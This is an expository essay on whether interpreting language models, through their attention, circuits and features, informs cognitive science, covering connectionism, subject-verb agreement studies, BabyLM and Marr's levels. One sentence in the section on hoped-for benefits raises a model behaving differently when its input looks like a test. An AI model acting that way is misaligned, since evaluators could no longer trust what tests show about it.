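# Interpreting generative models as a contribution to cognitive science

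## Generative models, interpretability and the study of the mind

A generative model is a neural network that has learned to produce data such as text or images. Language models, the best-known kind, write text one piece at a time and are used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design how these networks learn, but nobody writes the computations the networks end up performing. Interpretability research tries to recover those computations. Much of this research aims to make artificial intelligence safer, but some of it bears on an older question in the study of the mind. Language models now converse, solve analogies and handle sentences with nested clauses, which until recently only people did. The question is whether finding out how a network writes a sentence also teaches researchers anything about how a person writes one.

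Explaining how a language model works might not explain anything about the human mind. A calculator and a child can get the same sum in different ways, and a full account of the calculator's chip explains nothing about the child. On the other hand, a language model is a working system that learned to produce fluent language from examples, and researchers with access to it can read and alter every number inside it. Nobody has comparable access to a living brain. How useful that access is depends on what the numbers are and how they produce text.

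### How a language model produces text

Before a language model can process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able", depending on the model's fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and everything that follows is arithmetic on these vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, which in most current models follow a design known as the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the contents of that channel after layer $\ell$, and we leave out a rescaling step, each layer performs two additions:

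$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Every component of a transformer adds its output to what is already there, so the final result is the original token vectors plus the sum of these contributions. A researcher can therefore ask what each component contributed, which is one reason transformers are suited to this kind of study.

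The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, which moves information between positions in the text. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", and that depends on "keys", although "cabinet" stands nearer. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$, or to itself, is

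$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. $\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multi-layer perceptron, a component that works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Roughly, attention carries information about and the perceptrons transform it, and several studies that Barez and colleagues cite also trace the recall of facts to the perceptrons.

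After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Training adjusts the weights, which are the entries of the matrices, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Companies usually then train the model further to turn it into an assistant.

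A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given text, change from one input to the next. Activations are the network's closest equivalent to the activity that neuroscientists record in a brain, and most of interpretability consists of reading or changing them.

### Image generators, and an older use of the same term

Many image generators work by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. A text description, converted into vectors, guides the estimates. Researchers can study the activations of these networks in similar ways, though they have mostly studied transformers that process language.

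Cognitive scientists used the term "generative model" in a different sense before any of these systems existed. They meant a mind's internal model of how things in the world cause sensations. According to some theories, the brain uses such a model to predict its sensory input and to work out what caused it. On these theories, someone who sees half a cup behind a book perceives a whole cup because the internal model supplies the hidden part. The success of a network that produces text is not by itself evidence that brains contain a generative model in this older sense.

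### Mechanistic interpretability, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. It goes beyond testing outputs because two models can give identical outputs in tests even though one uses a general method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. According to Barez and colleagues, work counts as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and intervenes on them to establish what causes what.

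Many individual neurons, each of which is one number among the activations, respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. This property, called polysemanticity, makes neurons hard to interpret, so researchers have turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many neurons. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. A feature that meets this requirement may still be only part of how the model represents the property. For instance, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

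A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out a task. The standard example uses attention heads called induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model tends to predict "B". This requires two heads. One copies information about each token to the next position, and the other uses that information to find a position that followed an earlier "A", then raises the probability of the token there.

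The word "mechanistic" causes a good deal of confusion. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of it. The strictest requires work to uncover causal mechanisms inside the network, while a looser technical use covers any inspection of a model's internals. "Mechanistic interpretability" can also mean the output of one particular community, whatever its methods, or the whole field of interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from methods that only highlight the pixels that matter to an output. When researchers applied his approach to language models, computational linguists had already been examining the internals of such models for years. Because the term has so many uses, it is a poor guide to the strength of a paper's evidence. The induction-head circuit itself falls short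 of the most demanding definition in *Mechanistic?*, which requires a complete causal path from input to output, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

### From connectionism to large language models

Cognitive science seeks to explain how people and other animals perceive, remember, reason and use language. Its explanations are typically pitched between neurons and behaviour, describing what information a mind represents and the steps by which it uses that information. David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis makes this more exact, and it also influenced early talk of "mechanisms" in networks. The field took shape in the mid-twentieth century, and its dominant approach treated thinking as computation over structured symbols, much like running a rule-based program.

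The rival approach, connectionism, modelled cognition with networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. The idea goes back to the 1940s but revived in the 1980s, when researchers learned to use a method called backpropagation to train networks with hidden layers, which sit between the input and output. They also showed how a pattern of activity across many units could represent a concept that no single unit stood for.

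Jeffrey Elman's work from this period comes close to present-day practice. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained small networks to predict the next item in a sequence. At each step the network received the current item and, as its memory, a copy of its hidden activations from the previous step. One sequence consisted of bits in groups of three, where the first two were random and the third was 1 only if they differed. After 600 passes through 3,000 bits, the prediction error fell at every third bit, the only point at which the next bit is predictable. Elman then examined the two hidden units and found that one became highly active when successive bits were the same and the other when they alternated. Networks that receive both bits at once solve the same problem differently, so knowing which function a system computes is not enough to know how it computes it.

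Elman also trained a network only to predict the next word in short sentences, where each word was an arbitrary code with no information about its meaning or grammar. When he grouped the words by the hidden activations they produced, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. In 1991 Elman moved on to sentences with embedded clauses. Barez and colleagues recount that he used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, to follow the hidden state as it changed from word to word. They count this analysis among the ancestors of mechanistic interpretability.

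The most influential objection came from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They granted that connectionists believed in mental representations, but argued that connectionism lacked a language of thought, meaning representations built from reusable parts by rules of combination. Human thought seems to need such parts, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John (systematicity), and people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts (productivity). Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, presents the argument as a dilemma. If a network has no compositional representations, it cannot explain these abilities. If it has them, it merely shows how to build a symbol system out of neuron-like units, and the symbolic theory still explains the abilities.

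Connectionists gave two answers, often together. Some held that human thinking is less systematic than the objection supposes, and that networks should not have to meet a standard people fail. Others argued that networks can have a new kind of structured representation that does more than implement the old symbols. For a long time there was little evidence for either answer, because the networks performed poorly.

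That changed with deep learning, which from the mid-2000s combined larger networks with better training methods, far more data and more computing power. In a 2023 experiment that Millière reports, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of artificial tasks in which it had to recombine known elements in new ways. The transformer reached human-like accuracy and made human-like errors without any built-in rules of composition. Good performance alone does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because their defenders have replied that the network must have acquired a symbol system during training. Deciding whether it has requires looking at the mechanism, which is how the new methods bear on the old debate. Millière interprets the evidence from interventions as pointing to mechanisms that differ in important ways from classical symbol systems, and leaves open whether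 they resemble those of people.

### Two hoped-for benefits

One reason people study the internals of neural networks is to make AI safer. Behavioural tests can mislead, especially if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, and examining the internals might reveal what the tests miss. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, arguments that language models pose an existential risk drew many newcomers into the mechanistic interpretability community. Barez and colleagues share the aim of safer AI, but they call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems largely untested.

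Researchers also hope to learn about human cognition by interpreting models. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for psychologists, distinguishes using a model to imitate people's answers from using its internal workings to investigate cognition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of mechanistic methods, proposes that theories of working memory or attention control could help researchers interpret circuits, and that circuits could inform theories of human reasoning. But *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a review of large AI models in brain science, concludes that evidence that such models capture genuine mechanisms of brain and cognition "remains limited", since a model can predict human data well and still work differently inside.

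Researchers disagree about whether one line of work can serve both safety and cognitive science. The methods overlap almost entirely, which suggests it can, but the needs differ. Someone responsible for a deployed system must know about that particular network, including any quirk that no human shares, and may be satisfied with an intervention that works even if nobody can fully explain why. For a psychologist, the quirks are mostly noise, and the best object of study may be a small model trained on about as much language as a child hears, because large models learn from vastly more. A disagreement within interpretability bears on this question. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a meeting at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give both safety and scientific understanding as reasons for the work, but they also plan a debate on whether it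 should be "pragmatic" or "ambitious". Pragmatic researchers look for useful interventions now, while ambitious ones want a complete causal account, which is closer to what a theory of cognition would need.

### The 2025 symposium in San Francisco

On 1 August 2025, the Cognitive Science Society held a symposium on the subject at its annual meeting. Anna Leshinskaya of the University of California, Irvine, and Taylor Webb of Microsoft Research organised it and invited speakers from computer science and psychology. In *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, they wrote that the symposium was needed because studies of language models' outputs had produced conflicting findings about the models' abilities, and because it was still unclear how the models produce those outputs.

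The talks revisited the 1980s debate with new methods. Ellie Pavlick argued that today's models differ in important ways from the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and that nobody should assume neural networks and traditional symbolic models are opposites. Jiahai Feng presented a mechanism by which models keep track of who has which job in a short text, a case of variable binding. Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson reported that some attention heads represent relations such as "opposite of" across languages and question formats, while more abstract relations such as "successor of" did not appear in the same form. Idan Blank took a question from psycholinguistics and asked whether any part of grammatical processing in models is independent of meaning. He found that the plausibility of a sentence affected even the attention heads most specialised for grammar, as it affects human readers.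 He also found that some heads distinguished who did what to whom, but that the models' overall representations of sentences did not integrate this information as people do.

One session is a modest sign, since the Cognitive Science Society's *Program for the 47th Annual Meeting* (2025) lists eleven numbered symposia, 208 talks and 1,127 posters. Still, the society's president, Roger Levy, reminded members in his opening letter that the connectionist movement within their own field had produced the core technology of modern AI. Four months later, on 7 December, interpretability researchers and cognitive scientists held CogInterp (2025), the first workshop on interpreting cognition in deep learning models, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in San Diego. Its organisers wanted to describe a network's processes at a level between tests of behaviour and the analysis of individual components,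 which is where psychologists usually describe people. They noted that AI researchers had not yet adopted many of psychology's tools for this, and attributed that partly to the separation between the two communities.

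## Choosing what claim about people a model can support

A researcher who has explained how a network performs a task can use that explanation to support weaker or stronger claims about people. The weakest is an existence proof. If a network without a particular built-in structure performs the task, then the task does not require that structure. More ambitiously, researchers can use the network as a source of hypotheses about people, or as a model system that they study in place of the human mind, much as they study mice in place of patients. The strongest claim is that the explanation of the network is also a theory of how people perform the task.

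Agreement between a subject and a distant verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", can illustrate all four. It is also a leading example in a recent dispute among linguists and cognitive scientists. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argued that language models can serve as model systems for studying language. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, many of them critical, and a reply.

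Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences does not reveal whether a model has learned agreement. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a probability of about $2^{-49}$ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and only $2^{-55}$, or 64 times less, to "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore hold the context constant and compare the two verb forms:

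$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) \;>\; P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

The comparison is repeated with singular subjects, so that a model cannot succeed merely by favouring one of the verbs. GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of the singular ones. People get 85% of such sentences right. The scores are close, but GPT-2 and people may still arrive at the verb in different ways.

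### Existence proofs and the argument over string statistics

To prove that subject-verb agreement requires no built-in grammar, researchers must show that a network without one matches the verb to its subject rather than relying on a shortcut. Even a program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

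In a 2025 study that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues dealt with this by training networks on English-like sentences in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The rules require different verbs in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", a kind of sentence absent from the training text. The networks favoured "is", as people do. The proof would fail if someone found a cue in the training text that revealed the subject rule, or another shortcut that produced the same results. A sound proof removes one argument for an innate grammar, that nothing else could work, but it leaves open how children learn agreement.

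Some linguists reject even this much. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". On this reasoning, language models cannot capture grammar because they learn from the statistics of strings, and Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple word statistics cannot capture it. But a system that learns from strings may still represent more than strings. Children, too, receive a stream of sound, not sentence diagrams. Probabilities don't rule out hierarchy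 either, since linguists have long used grammars that attach a probability to each rule for building a phrase.

The reply refutes the claim that language models cannot, in principle, represent phrases. Finding out whether a particular model does represent them requires experiments. For this, Futrell and Mahowald rely on studies that change a model's internal states, including work on questions in which a word at the front belongs in a gap later in the sentence.

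A subtler objection compares neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles he used to describe the planets' paths. Epicycles can fit any path, so fitting the planets' paths doesn't explain why planets move as they do. If neural networks can likewise approximate any pattern, their success with language is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald answer by appealing to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have usually located this bias in a universal grammar, an innate restriction on which languages a child can consider at all. Machine-learning researchers once thought learners needed similar restrictions, because a learner flexible enough to memorise its training data should generalise badly. Around the late 2010s, they found that making networks even more flexible often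 improved generalisation again, probably because large networks have a soft bias towards simple solutions, although they can represent complicated ones.

In the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, a network that can approximate anything could have learned either agreement rule, so its flexibility does not explain why it learned agreement with the subject.

Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald quote, doubt that the contrast between soft and hard restrictions makes sense. They point out that every learner has a hard restriction, because it can only consider computable hypotheses. They also question whether a neural network should be called a general-purpose learner, since its preferences depend on its architecture. Futrell and Mahowald reply that these definitions make every learner both restricted and specialised, so the terms no longer distinguish one learner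 from another. Psychologists use "general-purpose" for a learner whose biases do not confine it to language, and neural networks meet that description. The reply seems right on this narrow point, but it shows only that such a bias could suffice for learning a language. Children might still have a hard, language-specific one.

### From a mechanism to a hypothesis about people

A network is a useful source of hypotheses when an explanation of its behaviour is precise enough to yield a new prediction about people. Researchers don't have to show first that the network resembles a mind, because they can test the prediction on people and reject the hypothesis if people behave otherwise.

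McGrath, Russin, Pavlick and Feiman addressed that last worry in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (2024). They reviewed studies that describe the inside of a network in psychological terms, by the functions that its parts serve, and argued that networks can therefore inform theories of cognition and its development. In their view, two camps assume that nobody can describe networks this way: enthusiasts, who conclude from the success of networks that psychological theories are obsolete, and sceptics, who conclude that networks are irrelevant to psychology.

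In 2021, for example, Lakretz and colleagues studied how a recurrent network, a descendant of Elman's design, handles agreement. They found that it kept track of a subject's number in a very small set of units, and that this mechanism failed on some sentences in which one long-distance agreement sits inside another. They then asked people to detect agreement errors in similar sentences. People made much the same pattern of mistakes, but stayed above chance on the hardest sentences, while the network fell below it. The network therefore led to a correct prediction about where people have trouble, and the mismatch suggests that people have some additional way of handling these sentences.

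Futrell and Mahowald also see a close parallel between transformers and cue-based retrieval, a theory of human reading. According to the theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a noun with the right properties, and other nouns that share some of those properties can interfere. Attention heads similarly select earlier words by matching a query against keys. The parallel suggests checking whether readers make mistakes in the same places where attention heads select the wrong noun. The parallel itself is not a new hypothesis about people, because psychologists had proposed the theory independently.

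### Whether language models are model systems

Researchers who call a network a model system expect findings about its mechanism to carry over to people. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) holds that a model must contain structured correspondences, meaning that its parts and the relations among them match those in the real system. For subject-verb agreement, some state of the network would have to correspond to a reader's memory of the subject's number, and the network would have to use that state as the reader uses the memory. If an intervention showed that the network relied on something with no human counterpart, that would be strong evidence against calling it a model system.

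Comparing scores cannot settle whether such a correspondence exists, whether the scores are similar or different. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that mistakes do not always reveal a lack of ability. People who get 15% of difficult agreement sentences wrong still know the rule, and the same could be true of GPT-2.

Futrell and Mahowald give a general reason to expect a match, which they take from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, but a problem that imposes many competing demands at once may have few solutions, so different systems that solve it should end up alike. The precedent is vision, where engineers trained a network to recognise objects and its layers turned out to resemble successive stages of the primate visual system. Language also imposes competing demands, since a speaker must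 store words, handle new contexts and do both quickly.

Resnik finds this unconvincing. He argues that language is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems, not only because one problem has competing demands. Biology also has counterexamples. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey in the sea, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers choose animals for similarities they already know about, not by such reasoning. They study influenza in ferrets, whose lungs share relevant physiology with human lungs, and tumours in mice, which share the relevant genetic pathways. Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours.

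Futrell and Mahowald dispute the premise about subproblems, citing evidence that people largely process sound, grammar and meaning together. They also argue that dolphin scientists who suddenly received sharks with easily examined brains would learn a great deal about what catching prey requires and whether the shark and dolphin mechanisms match at a more abstract level. This is a good argument for studying language models, but only as a source of hypotheses. A dolphin scientist who expected to find electric sensing in dolphins because sharks have it would be wrong.

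Part of the disagreement is about what "model system" means. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are model systems because they show how a system can learn and represent linguistic structure, which gives researchers hypotheses about the brain. Resnik requires correspondences that researchers already have good reason to believe in. By his standard, agreement in transformers is at most a promising candidate.

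Resnik does see a use for language models as tools, which commits nobody to a claim about how people think. For instance, a researcher can take a model's next-word probabilities as an estimate of what readers expect and feed them into a separate theory of memory. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, examine this kind of use more closely. Psycholinguists often calculate a word's surprisal, which is higher the less probable the word is in its context:

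$$s(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

People take longer to read less predictable words, and surprisal describes this well across languages. This reminds Nair and Phillips of the 1960s, when psychologists tried to predict how hard a sentence is from the number of grammatical operations that produce it. That theory had some true insights but failed in too many cases. Surprisal also fits some cases poorly, including the difficulty readers have when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one they first assumed. In the agreement example, the surprisal of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" predicts how disruptive the wrong verb will be but doesn't describe how a reader recovers the subject.

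Nair and Phillips say that surprisal, in Marr's terms, describes what the mind computes, while psycholinguists also want to know the algorithm. They would rather model the process itself, and they favour predictive coding, in which each level of a system predicts the activity below it and passes on the errors. This is close to the older sense of "generative model". In a 2026 study that Nair and Resnik co-authored, one such model predicted natural reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers must say which level they are explaining. They differ from Nair and Phillips mainly in how much weight they give the parallels found so far, though they do not claim that these settle the matter.

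### How much text a child and a model receive

A model might process agreement as adults do and still have learned it in a way no child could. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz stress that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models do. A child probably hears no more than about 100 million words by early adolescence, while companies train their largest models on trillions. Kodner and colleagues consider children's ability to learn from so little data the central mystery of language learning.

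The gap in training data weakens an existence proof that is meant to apply to children. A model trained on trillions of words proves only that a learner without built-in grammar can acquire agreement from that much text. To draw conclusions about what a child could do, researchers need a model trained on about as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, was designed for this. Entrants could train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, and much of the text was transcribed speech, including speech to children. The organisers reported that, on the challenge's tests, the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. However, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

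Futrell and Mahowald accept that the gap is real and that models and children also differ in how their learning progresses, but not that an innate grammar must fill the gap. When researchers built hierarchical structure into networks in various ways, the networks learned somewhat more efficiently, but still far less efficiently than humans. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that the burden is now on formal linguists, who have not produced a rival system that learns language in practice. This second argument is weaker, because the lack of a working rival is a problem for engineers but doesn't show that a theory of children's learning is false.

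In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald call the habit of treating the present limits of language models as permanent the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". They give an example from the 1980s, when Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised a network that formed English past tenses. Much of their criticism concerned the network's peculiar way of coding the sounds of words. The criticism was fair, but later networks dropped that coding. Futrell and Mahowald also answer a complaint by Bolhuis and colleagues about AI's energy use. They note that linguists often train small models from scratch within hours, and that the electricity for one costs about 36 cents.

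This diagnosis is useful against the argument that language models' current shortcomings prove a limitation in principle, but it doesn't justify crediting the models with successes they haven't yet achieved. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge this, writing that it will be informative if models turn out to be unable to learn certain structures from a human-sized amount of text.

### Impossible languages

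Another way to test whether models learn as people do is to train them on languages with rules that no human language has. For example, no known language places a grammatical marker by counting words, and many linguists think children could not acquire such a rule in the normal way. If a model learned a language with this rule as easily as English, its learning biases would seem to differ from a child's.

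Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the 100-million-word BabyLM text and on altered versions of it, and tested them repeatedly during training. In some versions they shuffled the words or reversed their order. In others they changed agreement by removing the verb's ending and putting a separate singular or plural marker four words after the verb, so "The key opens the old garden door" would become "The key open the old garden door S". In a control version the marker came directly after the verb.

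Futrell and Mahowald co-authored the GPT-2 experiment, which concluded that GPT-2 had more trouble learning the impossible languages than English. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that language models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the languages that do cause trouble are more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald respond that every impossible variant in the GPT-2 experiment was harder to learn than English. That corrects the record for one study, but it does not answer the point about complexity, because a shuffled language would be hard for almost any learner, human or not.

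The counting rule is a better test because it is regular and easy to state. But Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. In the control version, a learner can place the marker by looking one word back, without any notion of a phrase. A general preference for relations between neighbouring words therefore explains the result at least as well as a preference for human-like grammar does. Futrell and Mahowald themselves think that language models have this general preference, and that it helps with language because related words tend to be close together.

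The human result is also uncertain. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, adults learned made-up rules of Italian, of a kind no language could have, about as accurately and quickly as real ones. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, increased with learning only for the real rules. People apparently learned the two kinds of rules through different mechanisms despite performing equally well, which suggests that learning curves alone are too coarse a test for models as well.

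Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, prefer to study which impossible languages are hard for a model to learn and infer its biases from the pattern. This is the more productive use of the experiments. If a model also learns the counting rule, an existence proof about English agreement still holds, because it concerns only whether a learner without built-in grammar can learn English agreement. The same result would seriously weaken a claim that the model learns as children do.

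### What a theory of human agreement would require

Futrell and Mahowald do not offer any existing language model as a theory of human language. They say that linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know. Rawski and Heinz call this centrism "an illusion". Steven Piantadosi went further than Futrell and Mahowald in 2023, arguing that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, which prompted the response from Kodner and colleagues.

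An explanation of a model would count as a theory of how people handle agreement only if it used one mechanism to account for the verbs people choose, the errors they make, the time they take and the way they learned. It would also have to hold for languages other than English, which supplies most of the evidence. *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, sets conditions for drawing conclusions about human processing from a model. The model's learning mechanism should be transparent and cognitively plausible, and it should train on no more text than a person could encounter in a lifetime. Researchers should also not assume that the model represents all of word meaning, since it has learned only from how words occur together. The largest commercial models exceed the limit on text, and companies disclose too little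 about their training for outsiders to judge the learning mechanism fully. A small model trained on BabyLM text can stay within the limit and still learn by an implausible method.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that critics should not judge models by how well they conform to one school's theory of grammar, or by whether they can judge explicitly that a sentence is grammatical, since young children use language well but cannot do this either. This is a fair constraint on the test for agreement. The test should compare models with what speakers do, and the human mechanism may not look like the rule in a grammar book.

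Suppose that no single part of a brain or a network represents the grammatical subject, and that many small influences together produce the right verb. Futrell and Mahowald think the concept of a subject would still be indispensable. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that compresses and predicts what a system does even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. In their commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether this pattern is in the language people produce or in their minds. English verbs agree with their subjects in any large body of text, whatever goes on in the writers' heads. A network trained on that text could capture the pattern completely without producing it the way the writers do, and only evidence about the writers can show whether the two processes match.

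## What brain research teaches about explaining networks, and where the two differ

A network and a writer might match in one respect and differ in another, so researchers have to say which respect they mean. One could explain how a cash register works by saying that it adds up prices, that it adds digit by digit and carries the tens, or that current flows through certain circuits. All three explanations are correct, and none replaces the others. David Marr, who studied vision, developed this observation into three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and what steps it takes to reach an answer. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

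*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends that every study of a network state its level of analysis. For subject-verb agreement, "this model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, "it finds the subject, works out its number and then matches the verb" is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" is a claim about implementation. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

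### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" will usually continue with "Paris". Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) analyze this task, called factual recall, level by level in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*.

At the computational level, they define a fact as a triple of a subject $S$ (France), a relation $R$ (capital) and an attribute $A$ (Paris). A domain $\mathcal{D}$, such as political geography, is a set of such triples. The model receives a triple with the attribute missing, which the symbol $\bot$ marks, and has to complete it:

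$$(S, R, \bot) \;\longmapsto\; (S, R, A) \in \mathcal{D}$$

This level also covers why the model recalls facts. Chatbot users expect true answers, which favours a system that can recall facts.

The definition does not say how the model finds the attribute. One candidate algorithm, which Vilas and colleagues base on earlier work by Chughtai and others, gives every word in the vocabulary three scores: one for its association with the subject, one for the relation and one for the two together. It then combines the scores and picks the highest. In the simplest version it adds them:

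$$A = \arg\max_{w} \left[ H_S(w) + H_R(w) + H_{S,R}(w) \right]$$

"France" might raise the scores of "Paris", "euro" and "wine", while "capital" raises "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". Only "Paris" gains from both. A different algorithm could also produce "Paris" by storing an answer for each pair of subject and relation and looking it up.

At the implementation level, the multi-layer perceptrons are good candidates for the parts that raise these scores. If we leave out some constants, a perceptron computes

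$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position in the text, $f$ is the nonlinear function, and the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from the perceptron's two matrices. Each $k_i$ works as a key that detects a pattern in the input, and the matching value $v_i$ adds associated information. (An attention head computes its keys and values afresh for each text, but these are fixed weights.) Vilas and colleagues put this key-value memory on a level of its own, for basic operations, between algorithm and implementation. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had included such a level in 1976, and later versions of the scheme dropped it.

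The account makes the testable prediction that some keys should respond strongly to "France" and that their values should promote attributes of France. An untrained network should show no such pattern.

Researchers can sometimes learn a lot without going below the computational level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that engineers choose a network's training objective, so researchers know that part of the explanation from the start. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers could use the objective to decide where to look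 for errors, but not to identify which steps inside the model produce them.

To study the steps, Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive psychologists, who have long inferred hidden mental processes from people's mistakes. People who see several coloured shapes at once sometimes combine the colour of one with the shape of another. Models that process both images and text make similar errors, and make more of them when the objects share features, which suggests that these models represent colour and shape separately and handle many objects in parallel. To study implementation, Ku and colleagues borrow from neuroscientists, who can use light to switch chosen cells on and off in animals, a technique called optogenetics. The nearest equivalent in a network is to replace the activations at a chosen place.

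The levels do not fit networks perfectly. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that the scheme is easy to apply trivially. One can say, for example, that a model's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the sequence of matrix multiplications. This description is true of every transformer and does not explain "Paris". An algorithmic explanation has to include what the vectors represent and what the multiplications accomplish.

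### Old problems of neuroscience in a new field

Davies and Khakzar compare current AI research to psychology before the 1960s. Behaviourists tried to explain human behaviour purely by stimulus and response, but they could not account for language learning or working memory, so psychologists turned to mental representations. Davies and Khakzar think the study of networks is ready for the same change. They divide the work into semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on them. Together these cover Marr's middle level.

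Vilas and colleagues are less confident that looking inside will be enough, because neuroscientists have long looked inside brains and know how it can go wrong. Their first complaint is that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and stop there. In work on factual recall, researchers had located information about facts in the middle perceptron layers of a GPT model. Hase and colleagues, whose study Vilas and colleagues discuss, found that locating a fact in this way did not show where to edit the model to correct it.

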